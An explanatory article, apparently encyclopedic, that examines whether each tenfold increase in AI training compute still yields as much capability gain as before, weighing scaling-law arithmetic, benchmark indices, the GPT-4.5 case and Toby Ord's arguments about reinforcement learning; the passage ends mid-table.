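# Are AI Capability Gains per Tenfold Increase in Training Compute Slowing?

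## What "gain per tenfold compute" means

Gain per tenfold compute is the amount by which an AI model's measured ability rises when its developer uses ten times as much arithmetic to train it. Developers have greatly increased that arithmetic over the past decade, and test scores have risen along with it. Researchers disagree about whether each new tenfold increase still brings as large a gain as the one before. Large investments depend on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

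### Compute, and where it goes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated the total at about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

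Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and training GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10²⁵. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.8 OOMs more. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train notable and leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. That is 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year, so a tenfold increase took roughly a year and a half.

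In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Inference compute is the computation a finished model performs each time it answers a question, and it grows with the length of the reasoning the model writes out first. Training compute normally means the total for the final training run and excludes inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from later training stages and from inference, so a model's score can rise with hardly any change in its measured training compute.

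The other axis needs a measure of ability, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, Epoch AI found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. That rate cannot last, because a model at 40% would reach 100% after five more tenfold increases. Researchers avoid this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one open-ended score, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no available scale has steps of equal size.

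### The scaling law for prediction error

The best-studied relation between compute and performance concerns prediction error rather than benchmark scores. Researchers call this error the loss. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050, across eight orders of magnitude. They fitted a pure power law. Later researchers, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, added a constant to get a better fit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the result as

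L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, A sets the scale, and α is the exponent. L∞ is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute anyone spent. Nobody can predict the next word of a text every time, so some error stays.

Only the part above the floor, A · C^(−α), depends on compute. Increasing C tenfold multiplies this excess by 10^(−α), whatever the starting value of C. With α = 0.05 the factor is 0.89, so a tenfold increase removes about 11% of the excess, whether it starts from 10²⁰ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

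Halving the excess requires multiplying compute by a factor M for which M^(−α) = 1/2, so M = 2^(1/α). With α = 0.05, that is 2²⁰, a little over a million. Each further halving multiplies compute by the same factor again. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling the law "a pretty bad scaling relationship" while granting that it holds over many orders of magnitude. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* expresses the same relationship in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by loss, and finds that accuracy grows only as the 1/20th power of compute.

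The millionfold figure is sensitive to the exponent, however. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the loss would take only about a hundred times the compute. The exponent also depends on how the analyst treats the floor. Subtracting a floor from the data makes the same fall in loss a larger share of what is left, so the fitted exponent is larger. Zhao warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent, and that the law is an empirical regularity within one family of experiments and may change slope when the data, the training method or the hardware regime changes. Whatever the exponent is, as long as it holds, each equal proportional improvement requires the same multiple of compute as the last.

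### Expensive gains and shrinking gains

The gain per tenfold compute can stay constant even when progress takes "a million times more compute for each halving", so that figure does not show that progress is slowing. Suppose a series of models scores 100, 110, 120 and 130 on an open-ended scale, at 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The last ten points took a hundred times as much additional compute as the first ten, but the gain per tenfold compute is 10 points at every step. If another series scores 100, 110, 117 and 121 at the same compute levels, its gain per tenfold shrinks from 10 points to 7 and then to 4.

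Both series appear to level off when plotted against raw FLOP. On a logarithmic compute axis, where each tenfold step takes up the same width, 100-110-120-130 forms a straight line and 100-110-117-121 flattens. The dispute is about whether capability gains flatten on this logarithmic plot. Ord's million-fold arithmetic describes how expensive it is to stay on the straight line, which is a serious but separate economic objection.

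Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts excess loss by the same percentage, so the raw drops get smaller. With an exponent of 0.05, an excess loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.71 over three tenfold increases. Each step removes about 11% of the remaining excess loss, but the raw drops are 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086. Shrinking raw drops are therefore not by themselves evidence that the power law is breaking down.

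Capability can rise in a straight line over time even though training compute is growing exponentially. This happens if developers multiply compute by a constant factor every year and each tenfold increase adds a constant amount of capability.

### Three quantities that get mixed up

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different rates as one.

The gain per year is the rise in the best available score over twelve months. For instance, Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a figure that does not take compute into account.

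The fixed-method slope is the gain per tenfold compute among models that share the same training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it using three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation had four models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so differences in capability within a generation can reasonably be attributed to compute.

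The frontier slope is the gain per tenfold compute along successive leading models. GPT-4 had more compute than GPT-3, but OpenAI had also learned a good deal in the three years between them, and the frontier slope includes the whole improvement, not just the part due to compute. A line through a mixed pool of models has a related problem. The 12 points on GPQA Diamond come from models with different developers and release dates, so they do not measure how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve any one training recipe.

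A simple equation connects the three. Ho and colleagues model capability as k · log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the fixed-method slope and b stands for the quality of the methods. Over a year, log F grows and b improves, so

**yearly gain = fixed-method slope × yearly growth in log compute + yearly gain from better methods**

The units have to match: a slope per tenfold goes with growth in OOMs. (Ho and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their k needs multiplying by about 2.3 to give a gain per tenfold.) Dividing the equation through by the growth in log compute gives the frontier slope:

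**frontier slope = fixed-method slope + yearly gain from better methods ÷ yearly growth in log compute**

When methods are improving and compute is growing, the frontier slope is steeper than the fixed-method slope. If compute growth slows while methods keep improving at the same pace, the frontier slope gets steeper, because each year's gain from methods is spread over a smaller proportional increase in compute.

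Some researchers prefer to count better methods as extra compute. *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling the economics of AI automation, describes effective compute as the FLOP count adjusted for algorithmic improvements that let each operation achieve more. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that new methods reach last year's capability with a sixth of the training compute, though their range runs from no saving at all to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, effective compute grows sixfold in a year even if training compute stays the same. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculates, with "huge error bars", that a further tenfold increase in effective compute lifts an AI by somewhat more than one standard deviation on the scale of human professionals. The word "effective" is easily dropped when this figure is quoted, but it matters because developers can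 get part of the tenfold increase from better algorithms.

The equation assumes that methods and compute contribute separately, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations save far more compute at large scale than at small scale, and that growth in compute may therefore account for much of the progress that earlier studies credited to new ideas. In that case, the equation still works for small changes if the gain from methods means the gain at the compute level in use at the time, but the two terms are no longer independent. If compute grows more slowly, the yearly gain from methods may fall too.

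### Two worked examples

All the numbers here are invented. In the starting year, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points if methods stay fixed. Developers raise compute by one order of magnitude that year, and better methods add another 5 points. The yearly gain is 10 × 1 + 5 = 15 points.

In the first example, the fixed-method slope then drops from 10 to 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Developers still raise compute tenfold each year, but good ideas now add 14 points a year instead of 5. The yearly gain is therefore 6 × 1 + 14 = 20 points, up from 15. Progress is a third faster, even though the gain from a tenfold increase in compute alone has fallen by 40%.

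In the second, the fixed-method slope rises from 10 to 12, but chips are scarce, so compute grows by only half an OOM (roughly threefold). Better methods add 4 points, so the yearly gain is 12 × 0.5 + 4 = 10. Progress has slowed by a third, although each tenfold increase in compute yields more than before.

| | Fixed-method slope (points per tenfold) | Compute growth (OOMs per year) | Gain from methods (points per year) | Gain per year (points) | Frontier slope (points per tenfold) |
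|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Good ideas, weaker scaling | 6 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Scarce chips, stronger scaling | 12 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

In the last column, the frontier slope rises from 15 to 20 in both examples, so a chart of leading models against compute would show the same steepening line whether the underlying effect of scaling had weakened or strengthened.

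The same difficulty arises with real findings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. The finding is strong evidence about the gain per year, but it is consistent with a fixed-method slope that rose, stayed level or fell, depending on how much the new methods contributed.

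Some people think a tenfold increase in training compute still adds at least as much capability as before. Others think each tenfold increase adds less, and that better methods and greater use of compute at inference have offset the decline. Sceptics of both views say public data are not enough to settle the question, because developers disclose little about how they train their leading models and, as Ho and colleagues concede, the available data are too thin for a detailed test of whether the effect of better methods changes with scale.

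## The case that gains are steady or rising

People who think scaling still works argue that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about as much capability now as it did a few years ago or, more boldly, that it adds more. The evidence for steady gains comes mostly from statistical studies that compare large numbers of models. The claim that gains are rising rests on how quickly the best models have improved since 2024.

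### One scale for many benchmarks

Both claims need a measure that can compare a weak old model with a strong new one, and single benchmarks are bad at this. As Ho and colleagues point out, OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much the more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3, two far stronger OpenAI models, would probably both ace WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions. Their solution was to fit a single formula to results from many benchmarks at once:

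score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

GPT-4, for example, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score 23% and 88%. The gap in capability is 1.05 in both cases, but the scores differ by only ten percentage points on WinoGrande, the easier test.

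Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The gaps are less of a problem because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third that has results on benchmarks from both. Ho and colleagues estimated the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that together come closest to the observed scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match, so they set the scale by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They also dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

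The formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Estimated capability also tracks the time horizon measured by the AI testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measurements. On the remaining models, they report an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). A single capability number still hides real differences between developers. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images.

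The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with more convenient units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

### Capability against compute

The fitting procedure uses neither training compute nor release date, so the capability measure doesn't assume the relationship with compute that it is used to test. When Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, the models fell roughly along a straight line. If each tenfold increase had added less capability than the last, the trend should have flattened at high compute, unless something else was offsetting the decline.

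The models with the most compute also tend to be the newest, so better methods could explain some of the gains that appear to come from compute. The fixed-method slope k from the three LLaMA generations avoids this problem. It averaged 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability when methods stay fixed.

That comes to roughly 9 ECI points, or a bit over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the fitted relationship, time horizon grows in proportion to e^(3.69C), so adding 0.39 to C makes it about four times as long. If the fit holds, a model that could manage 15-minute tasks would then manage hour-long ones. Ho and colleagues call this way of interpreting the scores fairly speculative.

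The slope, combined with gains from better methods, roughly matches the observed pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best available capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). If training compute grew fivefold a year, it contributed 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. They estimate that better methods contributed another 0.297, for a total of 0.57. If compute grew fourfold a year, the total would be 0.53.

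The match shows that the estimates are consistent with each other, but not that k is correct or has stayed the same. Ho and colleagues calculate b, the quality of a model's methods, by subtracting k · ln F from its capability, so any capability they don't credit to compute is credited to methods. If k were half as large, compute's share would fall to about 0.13 and the share for methods would rise to about 0.43, but the total would still be 0.57.

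A better argument for a steady slope is that yearly progress has not slowed. If k had been falling for years while developers kept multiplying compute at the same rate, progress should have slowed unless methods were improving ever faster and happened to make up the difference. Anyone who believes that k has fallen therefore has to explain why methods sped up at the right moment. The rise of reasoning models offers an explanation for the period since 2024, but the years before are harder to explain.

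The direct evidence on k is also limited to twelve models, and the slope differs noticeably between their three generations. The newest generation, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, before the first reasoning models, although Ho and colleagues had benchmark results for models released up to 17 November 2025.

### Scale at the frontier

A much larger sample points the same way. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether the leading companies do well because of proprietary techniques or because they have more compute. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

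They converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which removes the ceiling at 100%. Then they fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + β · log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The sample is split into three periods, and the period effect captures improvements shared across the field. The developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better at a given level of compute. The remainder is specific to each model. Because the equation accounts for period and developer, β is closer to a fixed-method slope than the slope of a single line fitted through all 809 models would be.

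A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The same gain in log-odds would take a model from 20% to about 36%, from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%, so the number of percentage points gained depends on the starting score.

Mertens and colleagues then split the scores of the best-scoring models from the first and last periods into parts. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, which led to their main finding that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. On a harder maths benchmark, MATH Level 5, the share was 75% at the start and 73% at the end. Across all the models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation, and two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they used it. On this evidence, clever technique matters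 a great deal for making small models good but has contributed much less to improving the best ones.

This result is about as favourable as any published for the view that scaling still works, but it depends heavily on which models count as the frontier. The training compute of the top-scoring models in the sample rose nearly 5,000-fold in about two and a half years. Epoch AI found that compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, which would have produced a fiftyfold increase at most over the same period.

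The starting model probably explains much of the discrepancy. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, inside the first period, and Epoch AI puts it almost 13 ECI points above Llama 2 70B. Starting the frontier at Llama 2 70B therefore places it well behind the real one and exaggerates how much compute had to grow to reach GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress in methods was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 0.7 in log-odds. As a rough correction, fiftyfold growth in actual compute would be worth about 1.3, so scale would still contribute about twice as much as shared progress in methods.

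The sample has a similar problem at its other end, where the best model is GPT-4.5, which lacked the long written-out reasoning of newer systems. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI scores 5 points higher. So the finding that scale drives the frontier applies to the era of ordinary language models and is little evidence about what has happened since. The equation also fits a single β to the entire sample, so if the slope fell over the period, the 0.79 would be an average, and readers couldn't detect the decline from that number alone.

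Mertens and colleagues argue, however, that if compute is what drives progress at the frontier, progress may slow significantly once companies can no longer expand compute at the old rate.

### The acceleration since 2024

The first evidence for the bolder claim is the top ECI score. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines in the analysis that put the score's recent growth at 14 points a year. One runs through 13 reasoning models, each the best of its kind when it came out, beginning with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The other runs through 10 non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and climbs only 6 points a year. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other in September 2024, so the new models brought a jump as well as a steeper climb.

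ECI scores rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released by mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5. At the end of that month, the best score was about 2.5 points below the trend line, within the 90% prediction interval. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI had by then switched the ECI to a different statistical method, announced on 4 November, so scores from before and after the switch may not be directly comparable.

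Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which dated the acceleration to April 2024, found that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A line with a bend beat a single straight line in 90% of resampled datasets by one standard test and in about 80% by a stricter one. But only 17 models set the frontier over the four years of data. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

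Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it found acceleration anyway 38% of the time on average. With that false-alarm rate, the ECI result would be weak evidence on its own.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each one, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results. For the three that accelerated, the best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

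WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have escaped notice. The three measures that did accelerate lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and RL works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of task may not have seen the same speed-up. (Whether part of the acceleration is an artefact of the index is a separate dispute.)

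Faster yearly progress implies a larger gain per tenfold increase in compute only if compute growth did not speed up as well. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the frontier gain per tenfold increase would have risen from about 9 ECI points on the non-reasoning trend to more than 20 on the reasoning trend. For the gain to have stayed at 9 points, compute would have had to grow 25- to 43-fold a year.

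The companies' spending doesn't suggest growth like that. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Training compute can grow faster than spending, because chips get cheaper for the work they do and a company can put more of its budget into one training run. But these effects would have to supply at least another sixfold increase every year. Capability gains per tenfold increase in compute therefore very probably did rise at the frontier.

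Individual models show the same pattern. The data behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis pair estimates of training compute with METR's time horizons, which makes it possible to compare OpenAI's successive generations. The last two columns are calculated from the others by simple arithmetic.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon (minutes) | Compute growth since previous model (OOMs) | Time horizon growth per tenfold compute |
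|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.04 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.15 | 2.2 | about 2× |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 | 1.8 | about 7× |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 | 0.5 | about 700× |

The final figure, a 700-fold gain per tenfold increase in compute, is too large to take literally. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times GPT-4's, although on these estimates it used only about three times the compute, and the 700 comes from extending that rate to a full tenfold increase. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also very uncertain, ranging from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the top of the range, the gain per tenfold increase falls to about 28-fold, still four times the gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the bottom, GPT-5 used slightly less compute than GPT-4, so the gain per tenfold increase is meaningless.

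### More from compute, or better methods?

One objection is that OpenAI changed how it trained its models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that added compute was not the main source of the improvement. Better training methods steepen the frontier slope even if the return to compute itself has not changed.

The fitted rates from Ho and colleagues show how much the two readings differ. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break in 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. Suppose first that k stayed at 0.168 and compute grew fivefold a year throughout. Compute then contributed 0.27 units a year in both periods, so the contribution from methods must have risen from 0.08 to 0.42. The compute needed to reach a given capability would have fallen by a factor of 1.6 a year before the break and 12 a year after it.

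The frontier scores fit equally well if methods instead kept contributing 0.08. In that case, k must have more than doubled, from 0.168 to 0.38, and a tenfold increase in compute would now add about 0.87 units, up from 0.39.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a month later. R1 improved on V3 by much more than its extra training compute would predict. Epoch AI's compute estimates count the same pre-training for both models and some further training for R1, which raises the total by about 18%, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9 points on Epoch AI's scale, the extra 18% should have added less than one point. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, a gain of 6.6 points.

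Almost all of that gain must have come from how DeepSeek used the extra training and from the longer reasoning R1 writes out when it answers. This is strong evidence that the jump when reasoning models arrived came from methods. It is weaker evidence about the steeper climb that followed, which could also reflect developers putting more compute into a kind of training where extra compute brings large gains. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed.

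Defenders of the bold claim can still argue that methods and compute are not easily separated. A new training method may change how much the next tenfold increase in compute is worth, as well as adding a fixed gain. If RL does raise k, the gain per tenfold increase in compute really has risen, even if better methods are the reason.

Settling this would require several reasoning models that share one recipe and differ only in compute, as the models within each LLaMA family do. The closest frontier example is OpenAI's GPT-5, released with the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The three score 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1 on Epoch AI's scale. Using them to estimate the score gain per tenfold increase in compute would require knowing the training compute of each, and that OpenAI did not train the smaller models on GPT-5's output. OpenAI has not published the compute figures or enough about the training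 to rule this out.

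## The case that gains are shrinking

If a new style of training produced the acceleration since 2024, whether it lasts depends largely on how long that training keeps producing gains. Toby Ord thinks the easy gains are nearly over. In a series of essays that began in January 2025, he argues that developers have three ways of turning compute into ability (pre-training, RL and inference) and that all three are very inefficient. In his account, pre-training drove progress up to GPT-4 and then stalled. RL took over and did well because developers were starting from almost nothing. That leaves inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

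### Pre-training after GPT-4

Ord starts from the loss graph of Kaplan and colleagues, on which loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. He thinks developers still had good reason to scale up. Early training runs cost little compared with what a large company could afford, so developers could multiply their spending many times over, and the possible payoff could justify a lot of waste. He worries about what happens when they can no longer increase spending this way.

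Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pre-training compute than the one before. The next hundredfold step did not follow. By early 2025, unnamed employees at leading companies had reported that attempts to go well past GPT-4 brought only modest gains. Ord suspects that a shortage of good text is the cause. The indexed web still holds about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level training run consumes, so the quantity of text alone should not have been the obstacle.

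A stall of this kind slows the growth of compute but doesn't by itself reduce the gain from each tenfold increase, much like the earlier example of scarce chips. But Ord also doubts that lower loss still brings as much useful ability as it used to. One example from the debate over his essays is a hypothetical model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as compute grew, because it could always learn more about nursery rhymes, but it would hardly improve at anything else. GPT-4-class models had already trained on a large share of the world's books, and adding more forum posts may do as little for them.

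### What GPT-4.5 showed

The best public test of that idea is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. It was the company's largest model and had no reasoning training. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* puts it at "possibly 10x more" than before, based on an OpenAI remark about orders of magnitude. In a later talk quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the project was "aiming for another 10x jump".

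The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09, a gain of 0.49. Their average rates predict a much larger one. A tenfold increase in compute should add 0.39, and just under two years of better methods at 0.297 a year should add another 0.58:

**expected gain = 0.39 + 0.58 = 0.97**

GPT-4.5 gained only half that much, but weak returns to compute can't explain the whole shortfall. If better methods had contributed the average 0.58, the tenfold increase in compute would have to have made the model slightly worse, by 0.09. That is implausible, so GPT-4.5 must have gained less than average from better methods.

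The reason is that the figure of 0.297 a year comes from leading models over the whole period, and every model in the data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it lacked that improvement. If the fixed-method slope has held steady, methods were adding only about 0.08 a year before the 2024 break in the trend. At that rate, the expected gain is 0.39 + 0.16 = 0.55, close to the actual gain.

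The gain from scaling looks smaller when GPT-4.5 is compared with GPT-4o, which scored 1.77 and already included some of the improvements made since GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 0.32 higher. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4 (OpenAI has not said), then ten times the compute plus some further work on methods added less than the 0.39 expected from compute alone. The shortfall is small, though. The three LLaMA generations have slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, which would make a tenfold increase worth 0.28 to 0.46, and GPT-4.5's gain falls within that range. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest fall in the slope or no fall.

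OpenAI gave mixed signals about GPT-4.5. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025) that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Chen said OpenAI projects each new model's performance from all the earlier ones, and that this model matched what it would expect of GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, said GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the company deleted the "frontier" line within hours.

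These statements can all be true, because a model can improve as much as its developer projected and still lose to smaller models trained to reason. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5 and renamed it when it failed to show an improvement across the board, which is harder to reconcile with Chen's account. The name "4.5" was fair, since a tenfold increase in compute is half of the usual hundredfold step between whole-numbered versions on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI may have hoped for a larger improvement than its own trend line implied.

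METR had a week to test an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and placed its performance between GPT-4o's and o1's. The system card gives its time horizon as around 30 minutes. GPT-4's is 5.4 minutes, so the horizon grew between five- and sixfold for roughly ten times the compute. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew about sevenfold per tenfold increase in compute. The decline is slight at most, and METR described its tests as quick experiments. The improvement was also uneven. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, GPT-4.5 got 78% right, against 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. The extra pre-training seems to have added a lot of knowledge but less skill at working through problems.

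Sceptics ask why OpenAI, if it was happy with GPT-4.5, did not build a reasoning model on top of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that more post-training (the stages after pre-training, including RL) brought better returns at the margin, and that doing it at scale on so large a model would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments. If that is right, GPT-4.5 shows that pre-training had become a less effective use of additional compute than post-training, which could happen even if pre-training was working as well as ever.

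### Reading RL off two charts

Ord is most pessimistic about RL. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. One showed accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other showed it rising with inference compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from those axes.

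Such a graph is still usable because the tick marks on a logarithmic axis bunch up before each power of ten, which lets a reader count tenfold steps without knowing where the axis begins. Ord reads both axes as covering almost exactly two steps, a hundredfold increase. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes four steps with RL, a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

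OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a similar graph for another version of AIME, covering o1's training and a further tenfold increase for o3. Ord reads it as showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. The last two columns below are calculated from his readings.

| Kind of compute | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold | Increase needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
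| Inference (o1 graph) | 20% to 80% | 100× | 30 | 100× |
| RL (o1 graph) | 33% to 66% | 100× | 16.5 | about 4,300× |
| RL (o3 graph) | 26% to 88% | 10,000× | 15.5 | about 7,400× |

The factor of 10,000 is therefore approximate. The slope determines how many times to multiply by ten, so a difference of a point or two in the slope changes the factor by thousands. The claim that RL's slope is about half of inference's is more robust. Converting the o1 readings from percentages to log-odds gives almost the same ratio.

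Ord also finds that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, which fits his rule that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a threefold increase in inference compute. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3. Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, and a tenfold increase is what the rule itself would lead him to guess.

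Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, points out that he estimates RL slopes from only a few data points, and that scaling trends are often sensitive to details outsiders can't see. Its best objection is that RL does not have one fixed slope. In a study of RL scaling, one training method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. A difference that large would be enough to eliminate the gap between RL and inference on the o1 graphs, and would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its result might not apply to them. Still, Epoch AI is probably right that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

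RL is also likely to be inefficient for a more basic reason. In pre-training, a model receives a correction for every token it predicts. In the kind of RL Ord describes, it may generate thousands of tokens before receiving feedback on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Better methods may narrow this large gap by extracting more information from each attempt.

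### Why RL looked so good at first

Ord argues that RL could be this inefficient and still have produced rapid progress since 2024, because it started out as such a tiny part of training that developers could repeatedly multiply RL compute by ten while barely changing total training compute.

Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points of capability. The numbers are invented, but the starting ratio is close to the one Ord uses for o1.

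| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total | Points gained per tenfold increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.09× | about 270 |
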